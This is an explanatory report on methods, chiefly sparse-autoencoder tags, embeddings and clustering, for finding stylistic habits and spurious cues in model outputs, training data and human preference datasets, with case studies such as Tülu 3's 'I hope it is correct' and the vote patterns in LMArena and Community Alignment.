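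Embeddings of whole answers tend to group them by topic. If a language model first reduces each pair of answers to a statement about style, most of the topic information is gone, and clustering the statements by their embeddings can group them by stylistic habit.

By the researchers' main measure, the average gap per hypothesis, tags did better. For Grok-4, the gaps in the paper's lists average about 33 points for tags, 15 for clustered differences and 11 for summaries. This average penalizes a method for adding small but real differences to its list. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, raise a further problem. They write a close equivalent of the gap as

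gap = f × (2a − 1)

Here f is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one of the two responses, and a is the share of those prompts on which that response came from the model the hypothesis predicted. One test model had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4 percent of prompts but was right every time, for a gap of 3.4 points. The hypothesis that its answers were shorter applied to 82.6 percent and was right 94.2 percent of the time, for a gap of 73 points. Ranking hypotheses by gap would put harmful advice far below short answers.

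Kempf and colleagues therefore scored frequency (f) and accuracy (a) separately on 500 held-out prompts. They improved the clustered-differences baseline and changed the tag method to give the reader model the prompt as well as the response, since an answer like "yes" means little without the question. Across three pairs of models, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often.

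The tag method and the language-model baseline differed in their level of description. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The baseline described this as using tables to organize information, while the tag method described it as more use of the pipe and hyphen characters. A simple pattern count confirmed the difference, with tables in 13.9 percent of the preview version's answers and 0.7 percent of the stable version's.

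Only the baseline detected that the model trained on risky advice wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Tags are poorly suited to measuring length, the best-documented spurious cue in preference data, because they record whether something occurs anywhere in a text. In another test, a model had learned to assume that its user was female, and neither method found this. The assumption rarely showed in the model's answers to the test prompts.

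### BehaviorBox: comparing predictions instead of answers

Two models can also differ in which existing texts they predict well. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for such differences word by word in about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. For each word, they combine a 768-dimensional embedding of the word in its context with the probability that each of two models gave it. They then train an SAE with 3,000 features on the combined vectors.

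The two probabilities are only 2 of the vector's 770 numbers and would barely affect the reconstruction error, so the SAE could ignore them. The researchers therefore scale them up until they make up 70 percent of the vector's magnitude. Weighting the probabilities more heavily made features track the gap between the models more closely, but the words in a feature then had less in common. The researchers keep a feature if, for its typical word, the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1 or one is more than about 2.7 times the other. A language model proposes a label, which the researchers check by hand.

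The results show that an average can hide differences between models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9, against 9.9 for the base model, yet it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. For instance, it was better at predicting exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" after "if you". These counts include several near-duplicates. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost the same perplexity but differed on more features than any other pairing. Many of these features involved tabs, spaces and quotation marks.

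Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether such differences carry over to writing by choosing eight strings from the features and counting them in 500 texts generated by each of two 13B models. For six strings, the model predicted to use the string more did so significantly more often. Only the results for tabs, "https" and commas would remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests. They did not compare their SAE with clustering on the same vectors, although earlier work on finding groups of errors used clustering. They also found that retraining the SAE from a different random start produced a partly different set of features.

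### Offensive content and stories

Tags can also reveal patterns within a single set of answers. Nick and Lily took 5,000 model responses from Chatbot Arena and searched for pairs of tags with a high NPMI, the measure of co-occurrence used in the tests with planted texts. Several tags for offensive content appeared with tags for narrative, which suggested that much of the offensive material was in stories, probably because users asked for it that way. A language model also read the data and proposed correlations, but this one was not among them.

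The link was weaker when a language model directly labelled each response as offensive or not, and as narrative or not. The two properties still tended to occur together, but Nick and Lily say the association is not extremely strong. They note that offensiveness is subjective, and that the tags for it often fire on harmless text.

The size of the dictionary adds to the problem, since it contains 537 features labeled "Offensive request from the user". If it also had 100 features for narrative, the two groups would form 53,700 pairs, and a few could reach a high NPMI even if stories in general were hardly more offensive than other responses. A high score for two narrow tags is therefore weak evidence of a link between the broad concepts in their labels.

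### Clustering by selected tags

Before clustering texts by their tags, an analyst can remove the tags that have nothing to do with the question. Jiang and colleagues call this targeted clustering. They embed a query such as "step by step reasoning", embed all the feature labels, and keep the features with labels closest to the query. They reduce these features to yes or no and compare every two texts by Jaccard similarity:

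J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two texts' sets of tags. If one text has tags 1, 2 and 3 and the other has tags 2, 3 and 4, they share two tags out of four, so J is 0.5. Tags that both texts lack do not count, which matters because most tags are absent from most texts.

The last step, spectral clustering, treats the texts as a network in which more similar texts have stronger links. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to divide the network into groups, cutting as little total link strength as possible.

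The researchers first tried this on 960 news paragraphs written by a language model. The paragraphs varied independently in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they focused on the past, present or future. For each property, a language model suggested search phrases, and the researchers clustered the paragraphs using only the tags that matched those phrases. The resulting clusters matched each property better than clusters from ordinary embeddings or from embeddings that accept instructions, both of which mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic.

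The fullest comparison with embeddings is the experiment described earlier on 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Embeddings grouped the solutions by topic, while the selected tags grouped them by style of reasoning. The researchers measured each group in two ways.

| Method | Group | Accuracy | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | Time, distance and speed | 0.42 | −16.0 |
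| | Costs and purchases | 0.94 | −45.9 |
| | Counting objects | 0.98 | −22.4 |
| Embedding with instruction | Time and duration | 0.52 | −15.0 |
| | Money | 0.98 | −40.1 |
| | Counting objects | 0.88 | −21.6 |
| Selected tags | Steps marked "First" and "Then" | 0.75 | −2.4 |
| | Reasons given with "so" and "since" | 0.55 | −4.2 |
| | Direct calculation | 0.73 | −4.3 |

Accuracy is the share of a group's solutions that a language model assigns back to that group, using only the descriptions of the three groups. Random guessing would score about 0.33. The groups from tags average 0.68, somewhat below the 0.78 and 0.79 for groups from the two embeddings, so they are real but less clear-cut.

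The z-score shows whether a group also stands out in the ordinary embedding space. It starts from conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's similarity that connects it to texts outside the group. A tight, well-separated group has low conductance. The researchers compare this value with the conductance of random groups of the same size:

z = (conductance of the group − average for random groups) / standard deviation for random groups

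If random groups average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a group at 0.66 has a z-score of −4 and a group at 0.30 has a z-score of −40. The tag groups score between −2 and −4, so someone clustering the ordinary embeddings would be unlikely to find them. Scores that low would still be uncommon for random groups, so the embeddings probably contain a little information about reasoning style. The z-score doesn't measure a group's quality, since groups formed in the embedding space will naturally look tight there.

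This demonstration used short, similarly formatted mathematics solutions rather than chats. A second attempt, on film descriptions, went less well. Tags selected for how the descriptions presented their characters produced five groups, and accuracy for one group was 0.17, below the 0.20 expected from guessing.

For chats, Jiang and colleagues compared clusters from the full set of tags with clusters from embeddings. On Arena responses, the two methods had similar typical accuracy, but accuracy varied more among the tag clusters. One embedding cluster, with an accuracy of 0.99, consisted of responses in which the assistant expressed confusion and asked for clarification. Embeddings can therefore group responses by behaviour when that behaviour takes up most of the text. The researchers did not cluster embeddings of the answers from Grok-4 or LLaVA-Next, so it is unknown whether this method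 would have missed those models' habits. A stray "nobody" in an otherwise normal answer would probably have too little effect on the embedding to form a cluster.

Targeted clustering failed on two sets of tweets, one labeled for sentiment and the other for emotion. Neither tags nor embeddings produced groups that matched the labels, and the researchers found no combination of search phrases and number of tags that worked. One likely reason is that every selected tag counts equally. If the dictionary has many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate one kind of sadness from another before it separates sadness from surprise.

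### Searching for a property

Once an analyst suspects a habit, they need to find more examples of it. Jiang and colleagues tested a method for this on six collections of 10,000 texts each, including Arena prompts and responses. The method selects features whose labels are close to a description of the property, optionally uses a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and ranks the texts by a weighted sum of the remaining features' activations.

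One query was for responses in which the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. An ordinary embedding search returned a text on that subject, about a model's memory becoming corrupted. The search with SAE features returned a response that was itself repetitive, repeating the same few words in French over and over.

In a stronger version of the embedding search, a language model writes example phrases, and the search finds texts close to them. The table compares this method with SAE features on four properties of Arena responses. The score is average precision, which is 1 when every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

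| Property of the response | Embedding search with example phrases | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself or is stuck in a loop | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Switches or mixes languages | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Is brief | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Asks the user a question | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The labels plausibly explain the result for brevity. The top feature for that query was about instructions requesting a short response, not about the response being short.

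Averaged over all queries, SAE features did better than the other method on chat responses, reasoning traces and short stories, worse on chat prompts, and nearly the same on biology abstracts and the Pile. The two methods also tended to rank different texts highest, and merging their rankings worked better than either method alone on five of the six collections.

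## Unintended links in fine-tuning and labelled data

A habit in a model's answers does not show where it came from. When the training data is public, an analyst can search it for a link that nobody seems to have intended, then test whether the model learned that link. Jiang and colleagues did this for the version of Tülu 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B.

### "I hope it is correct"

The researchers used their NPMI-based search on 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data to find tags in the prompts that went with unexpected tags in the responses. Prompts tagged for mathematics, lists or LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) tended to have responses tagged for hope.

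Formulas have no natural connection to hope, so the researchers read the examples behind the link. They found mathematics prompts whose responses contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The tags had indicated only a general theme of hope.

The sentence came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers gave GPT-4o one of about 250,000 short descriptions of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem specific to that person. GPT-4o then wrote a solution in several steps. About 220,000 of the paper's 939,344 SFT prompts, or 23 percent, are mathematics problems made this way. Jiang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the developers wanted Tülu 3 itself to learn the sentence.

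The developers had cleaned the data only for problems they already had in mind. They removed empty responses and responses that gave information about models or their developers. They also searched for overlap with benchmark questions, but they searched only the prompts, so they could not have found a sentence that kept recurring in the responses this way.

None of the language-model baseline's 100 proposals connected mathematics with hope. Jiang and colleagues split the 10,000 examples into ten batches and asked a language model for up to ten interesting links in each. Most of the 20 proposals that the paper prints restate the task, such as that requests for JSON go with JSON output, or that requests for a translation into English go with an English translation. The sentence expressing hope was probably common enough to find. If the instruction applied to all the mathematics problems written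 for a described person, each batch would have held more than 200 copies of the sentence. The model may have treated a stock closing remark as too trivial to report.

Jiang and colleagues do not report clustering embeddings of the Tülu data, so this case does not show that clustering would have failed. Clustering the prompts would probably have grouped many of the mathematics problems, and anyone who read a few dozen of the answers might have noticed the repetition. Counting repeated phrases in the responses would be simpler and would find the sentence, but the analyst would then have to work out which prompts it went with.

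The tag search can also miss links. The researchers analyzed only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they could not have found a cue that appears only in long conversations. The search also works only if the SAE has a suitable feature. When they repeated the planted-text test with an SAE of about 16,000 features, trained on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, they recovered none of the planted links. For instance, that SAE had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label.

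### Which prompts trigger the sentence

Jiang and colleagues then compared tags between splits of the data to find out what set the affected prompts apart, much as they had compared the answers of different models. Comparing mathematics prompts whose answers contain the sentence with those whose answers lack it, for example, holds the subject constant and leaves the other differences. They identified five candidate triggers, which concerned the subject of the problem, how it was set out and the people in it.

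The existing data could not settle which of these mattered to the model. If most problems with several parts also have a named character, the sentence will go with both properties, even if the model responds to only one. The researchers therefore had a language model write new problems in which the properties varied separately. They used three layouts:

- two or three numbered parts
- a single part with no list
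- a single part that presents its information as a list

They combined each of these with a named character, an unnamed character, or no character or scenario, giving nine combinations for each type of question. For instance, a problem with a list but only one part helps separate the effect of list formatting from the effect of having several questions to answer.

Tülu 3 had learned to produce the sentence in response to mathematics problems with several parts and a character. It did so less often when a problem had a single part and no character. It also produced the sentence for some coding problems of intermediate difficulty that had both features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's assistant built on the same base model, never used the sentence.

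The spread to coding is the most informative result, because a model that had learned only to end mathematics solutions with the sentence would not be expected to use it in coding answers. The training data also contained about 35,000 Python problems written for specific personas, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, so they probably did not follow GPT-4o's formatting instruction. Tülu 3 seems to have learned to associate the sentence partly with the form of the prompt.

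The mix of mathematics data may explain why form mattered. About 114,000 more mathematics prompts came from two other collections. If their answers lacked the sentence, the subject alone would not be enough to predict when it appeared, but a character or a series of numbered parts would help to distinguish problems from the source that had it. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The researchers also did not retrain Tülu 3 after deleting the sentence from its data, which would have been the most direct check. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a weaker control because Meta fine-tuned it on entirely different data. Still, the sentence is unusual and appears in both the training data and Tülu 3's answers, so the data is almost certainly the source.

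If the developers wanted to remove the habit, deleting the sentence would probably be better than dropping the data. *Tulu 3* reports that leaving out all the data written for described people, which covered mathematics, coding and instruction following, lowered the 8B model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.8 to 53.6. Its score on MATH fell from 31.5 to 30.1.

### Offensive comments and the sources of the Pile

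Jiang and colleagues also searched for links within single texts. In 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments, a dataset with toxicity labels, tags for offensive language occurred together with tags for race, gender and religion.

Many feature labels are narrow or inaccurate, so the researchers checked the broader pattern separately. They used a language model to classify whether each comment was offensive and whether it mentioned topics such as religion, atheism, women, Black people or white people. This confirmed most of the links.

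NPMI is symmetric, so it does not show the direction of such a link. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, 200 are offensive, 50 mention a religion, and 30 fall into both groups. Then 60 percent of the comments that mention a religion are offensive, but only 15 percent of the offensive comments mention a religion. The first figure matters more to someone training a toxicity classifier, because the classifier could learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity. Jiang and colleagues also computed the larger of these two percentages for each pair. They mainly used NPMI because more pairs scored highly on this second measure, which made it harder to choose a cutoff.

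Part of the link could come from how it was measured. If the reader model's features for offensive language respond too readily to comments about race or religion, the tags will occur together even when the comments are polite. The language model that checked the comments could make the same mistake. Human judgements are a useful additional check, though human labellers can share the bias.

In 5,000 texts from the Pile, the search found two links that were easier to explain. Tags for questions and answers appeared with tags for software in StackExchange-style discussions (StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites). Tags for biography appeared with tags for categories in Wikipedia articles that still had their lists of categories attached. Both sites are major sources of the Pile.

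The language-model baseline did well here. It proposed several versions of the link between programming and question-and-answer forums, one of which had an NPMI of 0.84 when a language model checked 1,000 texts for both properties. It also found place names in Wikipedia-like entries, and category data attached to descriptions of places. Embedding clustering would probably have grouped the programming questions too, since they share a topic and a source.

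On CivilComments, the baseline mostly proposed links within political argument, such as between sarcasm and criticism of politicians, or between discussion of immigration and accusations of racism. It also proposed a link between criticism of media bias and Russian interference in elections, but none of the 1,000 comments checked contained both.

Jiang and colleagues tested the quality of the tag pairs more generally on both datasets. They took pairs with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels, wrote a new label for each tag, and had a language model judge whether each property was present in a subset of 1,000 texts. They then recalculated the NPMI from these judgements. The scores were generally higher than for three alternatives:

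- links proposed by the language-model baseline
- 100 pairs of tags chosen at random
- pairs of topics from a correlated topic model, an older method that infers topics from words that occur together

The comparison somewhat favours tags because the researchers had already selected the tag pairs for high NPMI, while they had only asked the language model for interesting links. They set the topic model to 100 topics and counted the five strongest in each text as present. Other settings might have given different results. The test shows that high-scoring tag pairs usually reflect properties that occur together, but not that the pairs are interesting. Some tags occur together merely because both fire on the same word, and the researchers suggest filtering such pairs out.

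### Source artefacts, social biases and learned cues

Software and questions are linked in the Pile because the collection includes a site where people ask about software. Such a link can appear even if the two properties are unrelated within every source. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts come from a forum where 90 percent of texts are questions and 90 percent concern software, and that both figures are 5 percent elsewhere. If the properties are independent within each group, about 83 texts will have both, compared with the 18 or so expected when the sources are ignored. The link disappears when each source is counted separately.

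The links in CivilComments would probably pass that check, because they reflect how people write about race, gender and religion. They are evidence of a social bias in the comments, which a developer may not want a model to learn even though the data accurately records what people wrote.

Neither finding shows that a model has learned anything, because Jiang and colleagues trained no model on these comments or web texts. Showing that a link is a learned cue requires varying the cue and observing a change in the model's behaviour, as they did with the new prompts for Tülu 3. A link can be both a dataset artefact and a learned cue. "I hope it is correct" began as an artefact of one source of mathematics problems, and the model then learned it as a cue.

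*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines a spurious link more narrowly. A trait is spurious if the model does not need it for the fine-tuning task and if the trait and the task are independent across the broad data used for pretraining. The hopeful sentence appears to fit, since solving a problem does not require it. The link between software and questions would not fit for a model pretrained on the Pile, because that data already contains the link. The definition would also exclude a social bias that is common in pretraining data, although such a bias can be just as unwanted.

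The definition helps explain why fine-tuning teaches such traits so readily. A trait that is independent of the task is less predictable to the pretrained model than the task itself, and the paper argues that it therefore produces a larger gradient, meaning a stronger push on the model's weights. The paper mainly concerns harmful personas, but the SFT loss suggests that the same could happen with a stock sentence. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The gradient on that token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, has size 1 − p. If the model gives the word "I" a probability of 0.01 after a finished solution, the gradient has size 0.99. For a digit that the model already predicts with probability 0.9, it is only 0.1. Larger gradients on unlikely tokens could explain why Tülu 3 learned the sentence, but not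 why it came to depend on characters and numbered parts.

### Features that go with a classifier's errors

When every text has a label, the search can be much narrower. SAEfarer, a tool described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searches for features associated with a text classifier's predictions and mistakes. Its main example is a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The SAE takes the classifier's own activations as input, not those of a separate reader model.

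For each feature, the tool collects the articles in which at least one token activates it and builds a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted labels. The user chooses a type of error, and the tool sorts all 6,144 features by the share of their articles with that error. For example, if a feature is active in 200 articles, and the model classifies 30 Sci/Tech articles among them as Business, the feature scores 15 percent. The user can also sort features by their overall error rate, or by the share of articles wrongly assigned to a given class.

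A feature can score highly without misleading the model. One example feature is associated with Sci/Tech articles that the model misclassifies as Business. An article about a technology company could reasonably belong to either class, so a feature for such companies would score highly. Some of the five PhD students who tried the tool found features with high error rates where the confusion between classes seemed reasonable. The tool showed them only short passages, so they could not tell whether the model or the original label was wrong.

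The examples do not establish any spurious cue. The closest candidate is a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons. Most of the articles shown for it are World news, and the model classifies them correctly. However, the model assigned one Business article containing the words "using 'em as weapons" to World. The word "weapons" may have misled it, but a single article is weak evidence, and the rest of the text could have caused the error. An analyst could test this by replacing the word or switching off the feature and checking whether the prediction changes. The paper reports neither test and notes that its rankings show correlation, not causation.

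Yes-or-no tags, including Jiang and colleagues', don't record how strongly a feature activates. For example, one feature activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle and only weakly on "shuttled" in an unrelated World article, but the ranking counts both as active. The model still classified the article correctly, so the stray activation did no visible harm.

The pilot study tested whether people could use the tool but did not test whether it helped them find spurious cues. Participants explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, although some complained that many features were hard to interpret. The study also did not compare the rankings with a simpler analysis of the same errors, such as counting words in the misclassified articles or clustering their embeddings.

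## What people's votes reward in seven preference datasets

Preference data suits this kind of search because every pair of responses comes with a verdict. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a separate SAE on each of seven datasets to learn how the responses in a pair differ and which differences go with winning:

- LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena
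- Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four responses
- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant
- PRISM, in which people talk with 21 models, often about contentious subjects
- Reddit, where upvotes decide between two comments on the same post
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety
- the preference data for Tülu 3, where a language model did most of the judging

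The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Correctness may decide those votes, and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore concern advice, opinion, creative writing and other requests where taste matters.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between the measurable and expressed preferences in a dataset. Measurable preferences are the ways the two responses in a pair consistently differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response wins. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the votes cannot show whether anyone would have preferred a religious one. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can inspect them before paying anyone to vote.

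Language models can give a narrow range of responses to the same prompt. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) drew sets of four responses from each of 21 language models on everyday prompts. On average, only 15 percent of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional or religious values, although many people in their survey preferred such responses. When they asked a model for four responses that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 percent. They used this kind of prompt to build the Community Alignment dataset.

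The SAE features differ between PRISM and Community Alignment, although annotators for both were told to start conversations about values. In PRISM, where each response came independently from one of many models, the features mostly concern tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they concern content, such as luxury versus budget travel or optimism versus criticism.

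### From embedding differences to named features

For each pair, Movva and colleagues embed response A and response B with an OpenAI model and subtract one embedding from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

The SAE then learns to reconstruct e_Δ, a vector of 1,536 numbers, from a dictionary of 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

A positive feature value z means that response A shows the property more, a negative value means that response B does, and zero means that the two responses do not differ in it. When the researchers tried a standard SAE, which allows only positive values, it tended to learn two features for each concept, one for each direction.

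A dictionary of 32 features is far smaller than the 65,536 that Jiang and colleagues used. Movva and colleagues found that larger dictionaries added mostly redundant features and predicted votes no better. However, on Community Alignment, 128 features yielded 72 distinct ones with usable labels, compared with 24 from the standard 32, so a rare cue may get its own feature only in the larger dictionary.

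The labelling procedure follows HypotheSAEs, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a label describing how the responses differ. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and judges which response fits the label better, answering +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The label's fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. The researchers try five labels per feature, keep the best, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

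That test removes labels that are no better than noise, but it is lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 passes, and the average fidelity was 0.33. Movva and colleagues treat a label as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values before relying on it.

### From features to votes

A logistic regression then estimates how each feature relates to the vote:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz + γx)

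Here y is 1 if response A won, σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, and x is the difference in word count. The researchers rescale z and x so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and fit α, β and γ to the votes. Because the regression includes x, β measures how the feature relates to winning among pairs with the same difference in length.

If β is 0.4, an increase of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds that A wins by e^0.4, or about 1.5. (The paper says "log-odds" here, but the formula multiplies the odds.) The increase would raise an even chance of winning to 60 percent and an 80 percent chance to 86 percent.

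Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate, which is easier to read. They refit the regression with a simpler variable, equal to 1 if A shows the feature more and 0 if B does, and leave out pairs where the feature is inactive. For each pair, they compute the predicted probability that A wins under both values, holding length constant, and then average the difference across pairs.

The change in win rate, Δ, compares having the feature with facing an opponent that has it, so it is about twice the distance from an even chance. Because the researchers shuffled which response came first, the response with the feature wins roughly (1 + Δ)/2 of the time. For refusals, Δ is −31 points, so the refusing response won about 34 or 35 percent of such pairs, rather than the 19 percent that subtracting 31 from 50 would give.

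### What won and what lost

The table shows some of the features, with changes in win rate in percentage points. Prevalence is the share of pairs in which the feature is active.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 | 9% |
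| Community Alignment | Narrative prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
| | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

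Preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting recurred across the datasets. Earlier research had documented both, so finding them here mainly confirms that the method works.

Voters' preference against refusals was the strongest effect in LMArena. In the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, one model declined a toxic or sexual request and the other complied, and voters almost always chose the one that complied. The preference for sexual content was partly separate, since it persisted when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature and when they removed the 8.8 percent of pairs in which either model had explicitly refused.

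The pairs in Community Alignment suggest that annotators penalized sustainability because responses raised it when users hadn't asked about it. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely reason, since 75 percent of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, someone asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. In another, someone wanted help building a first website, and the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

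Zhang and colleagues' sampling method probably explains why such answers exist. For the first turn of each conversation, the model wrote three responses under an instruction to represent diverse values and a fourth as its default answer. A model told to represent diverse values when answering a question about evening wear may well bring up sustainability. Other features fit this explanation. Responses also lost when they offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25 points), and won when they gave concrete suggestions without making the question ethical or philosophical (+36 points).

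Politics may still play some part, since the size of the sustainability penalty varied significantly with annotators' political views and with their country.

In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred direct answers to uncertain or evasive ones. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these votes might learn to avoid expressing any doubt, and they cite earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. However, the feature for uncertain or evasive answers could activate both on responses that admit a gap in knowledge and on responses that dodge an easy question, and its coefficient does not show how much of the penalty belongs to each.

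### Preferences that reverse

Each dataset has its own SAE, so the researchers could not directly compare coefficients across datasets. Instead, they picked a dozen general features and had GPT-5-mini judge which response in a pair showed more of each feature, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. They then repeated the regression on these judgments.

Several preferences reversed between datasets. Giving a flippant joke instead of advice raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against that tone. Reddit users liked responses that were critical and stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

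The researchers chose these features partly because they looked interesting, so the comparison does not show how common reversals are. It also does not show whether reversals come from different voters or different settings. The same person might enjoy a joke under a Reddit post and dislike one in a conversation about abortion.

The reversals matter because developers often mix preference datasets, and standard preference training doesn't account for which dataset a vote came from. If jokes win votes in one dataset and lose them in another, the effects may cancel out, or the larger dataset may determine how the model behaves everywhere. Refusals are a more serious case, since LMArena voters penalize them while PKU-SafeRLHF annotators penalize responses that fulfil harmful requests.

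### Stand-ins and real preferences

Sustainability is the clearest spurious cue on the list. The annotators probably objected to irrelevant content that happened to mention sustainability. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize any mention of the environment, even in answers to people who ask about it. Votes on prompts where sustainability is relevant would help show whether annotators object to the topic or only to its irrelevance.

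More votes would not help in the same way with refusals in LMArena. People who asked for explicit stories and voted for them presumably wanted them, so the penalty on refusing would reflect a real preference, but a developer may not want a model to adopt it. The penalty also covers both good and bad refusals. A developer may be glad to learn that people dislike needless refusals, but a model trained on the votes could learn to comply with every request.

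It is harder to tell whether formatting is a spurious cue. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, so votes for them may reward something useful. But if the better models in LMArena also use more Markdown, votes for their content will look like votes for their headings, even after controlling for length. Community Alignment avoids differences between models because all four responses came from one model, but the default answer may still have differed from the other three in both layout and focus.

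An average can also hide disagreement between annotators. Movva and colleagues let the coefficient vary between annotators in Community Alignment and found that preferences about lists varied most. They estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs, and the same calculation suggests that about 10 percent favoured sustainability. Giving each annotator a personal coefficient for lists, learned from up to 16 conversations, improved predictions of that person's other votes by about 1 percent.

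None of these coefficients shows what caused a vote. Movva and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced anyone. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student liked small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and nothing in a standard preference model rules out alphabetical order as the reason.

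As a remedy, they showed people what a model would infer from each choice and let them correct the inference. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, these corrections improved predictions of later choices. Another approach would be to rewrite a response so that only one feature changes and collect new votes, but Movva and colleagues worked only with existing votes.

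### What the SAE keeps from the embeddings

To measure how well the features explain votes, Movva and colleagues predicted votes from all the features together and calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of A winning to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. They compared the result with a regression on the full embedding differences and with a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. The last column shows the SAE features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

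| Dataset | SAE features | Embedding differences | Reward model | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

Four active features per pair predict votes on LMArena nearly as well as a reward model that reads the full text. On HH-RLHF they miss most of what predicts the votes, so the penalty on uncertainty accounts for only a small part of the votes there. Much of this loss occurs before the SAE is applied, since the embedding differences achieve only about half of the reward model's gain.

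On average, the SAE features keep 84 percent of the embeddings' gain over guessing. They cannot exceed 100 percent, because all of the SAE's information about the responses comes from the embeddings. Their advantage is that a developer can read a list of 32 features and recognize "refuses user's request" as a problem.

This also limits what the method can find. Ordinary embeddings preserve linking phrases poorly, so if votes depended on one, this SAE could easily miss it. An SAE trained on a reader model's activations might detect it.

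The researchers checked whether simpler features drawn from the same vectors would be as easy to interpret. They replaced the SAE's features with the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most, and then with the top 32 principal components, the directions along which the differences vary most. On average, 19.6 SAE features per dataset passed the fidelity test, compared with 12.7 embedding dimensions and 4.9 principal components.

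They did not try embedding clustering. Clustering the differences between paired responses' embeddings might have worked better than clustering whole responses, because subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of the topic. A short refusal paired with a long, compliant story should give a similar difference whatever the story is about, so the pairs with refusals could well have formed a cluster.

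Three further checks concern the features' meaning:

- **Annotators' explanations.** Some annotators for Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response. In 5,000 pairs, a language model found that at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60.4 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent for four random inactive features. A match required only the same subject, so a feature about avoiding sustainability would match a comment that praised it.
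- **Outside ratings.** Three machine-learning researchers who had not worked on the project rated 47 features that predicted votes. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Nobody asked the raters whether the features were new to them.
- **Repetition.** On HH-RLHF, a different random start and a different embedding model both produced similar features.

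### Simpler methods on the same votes

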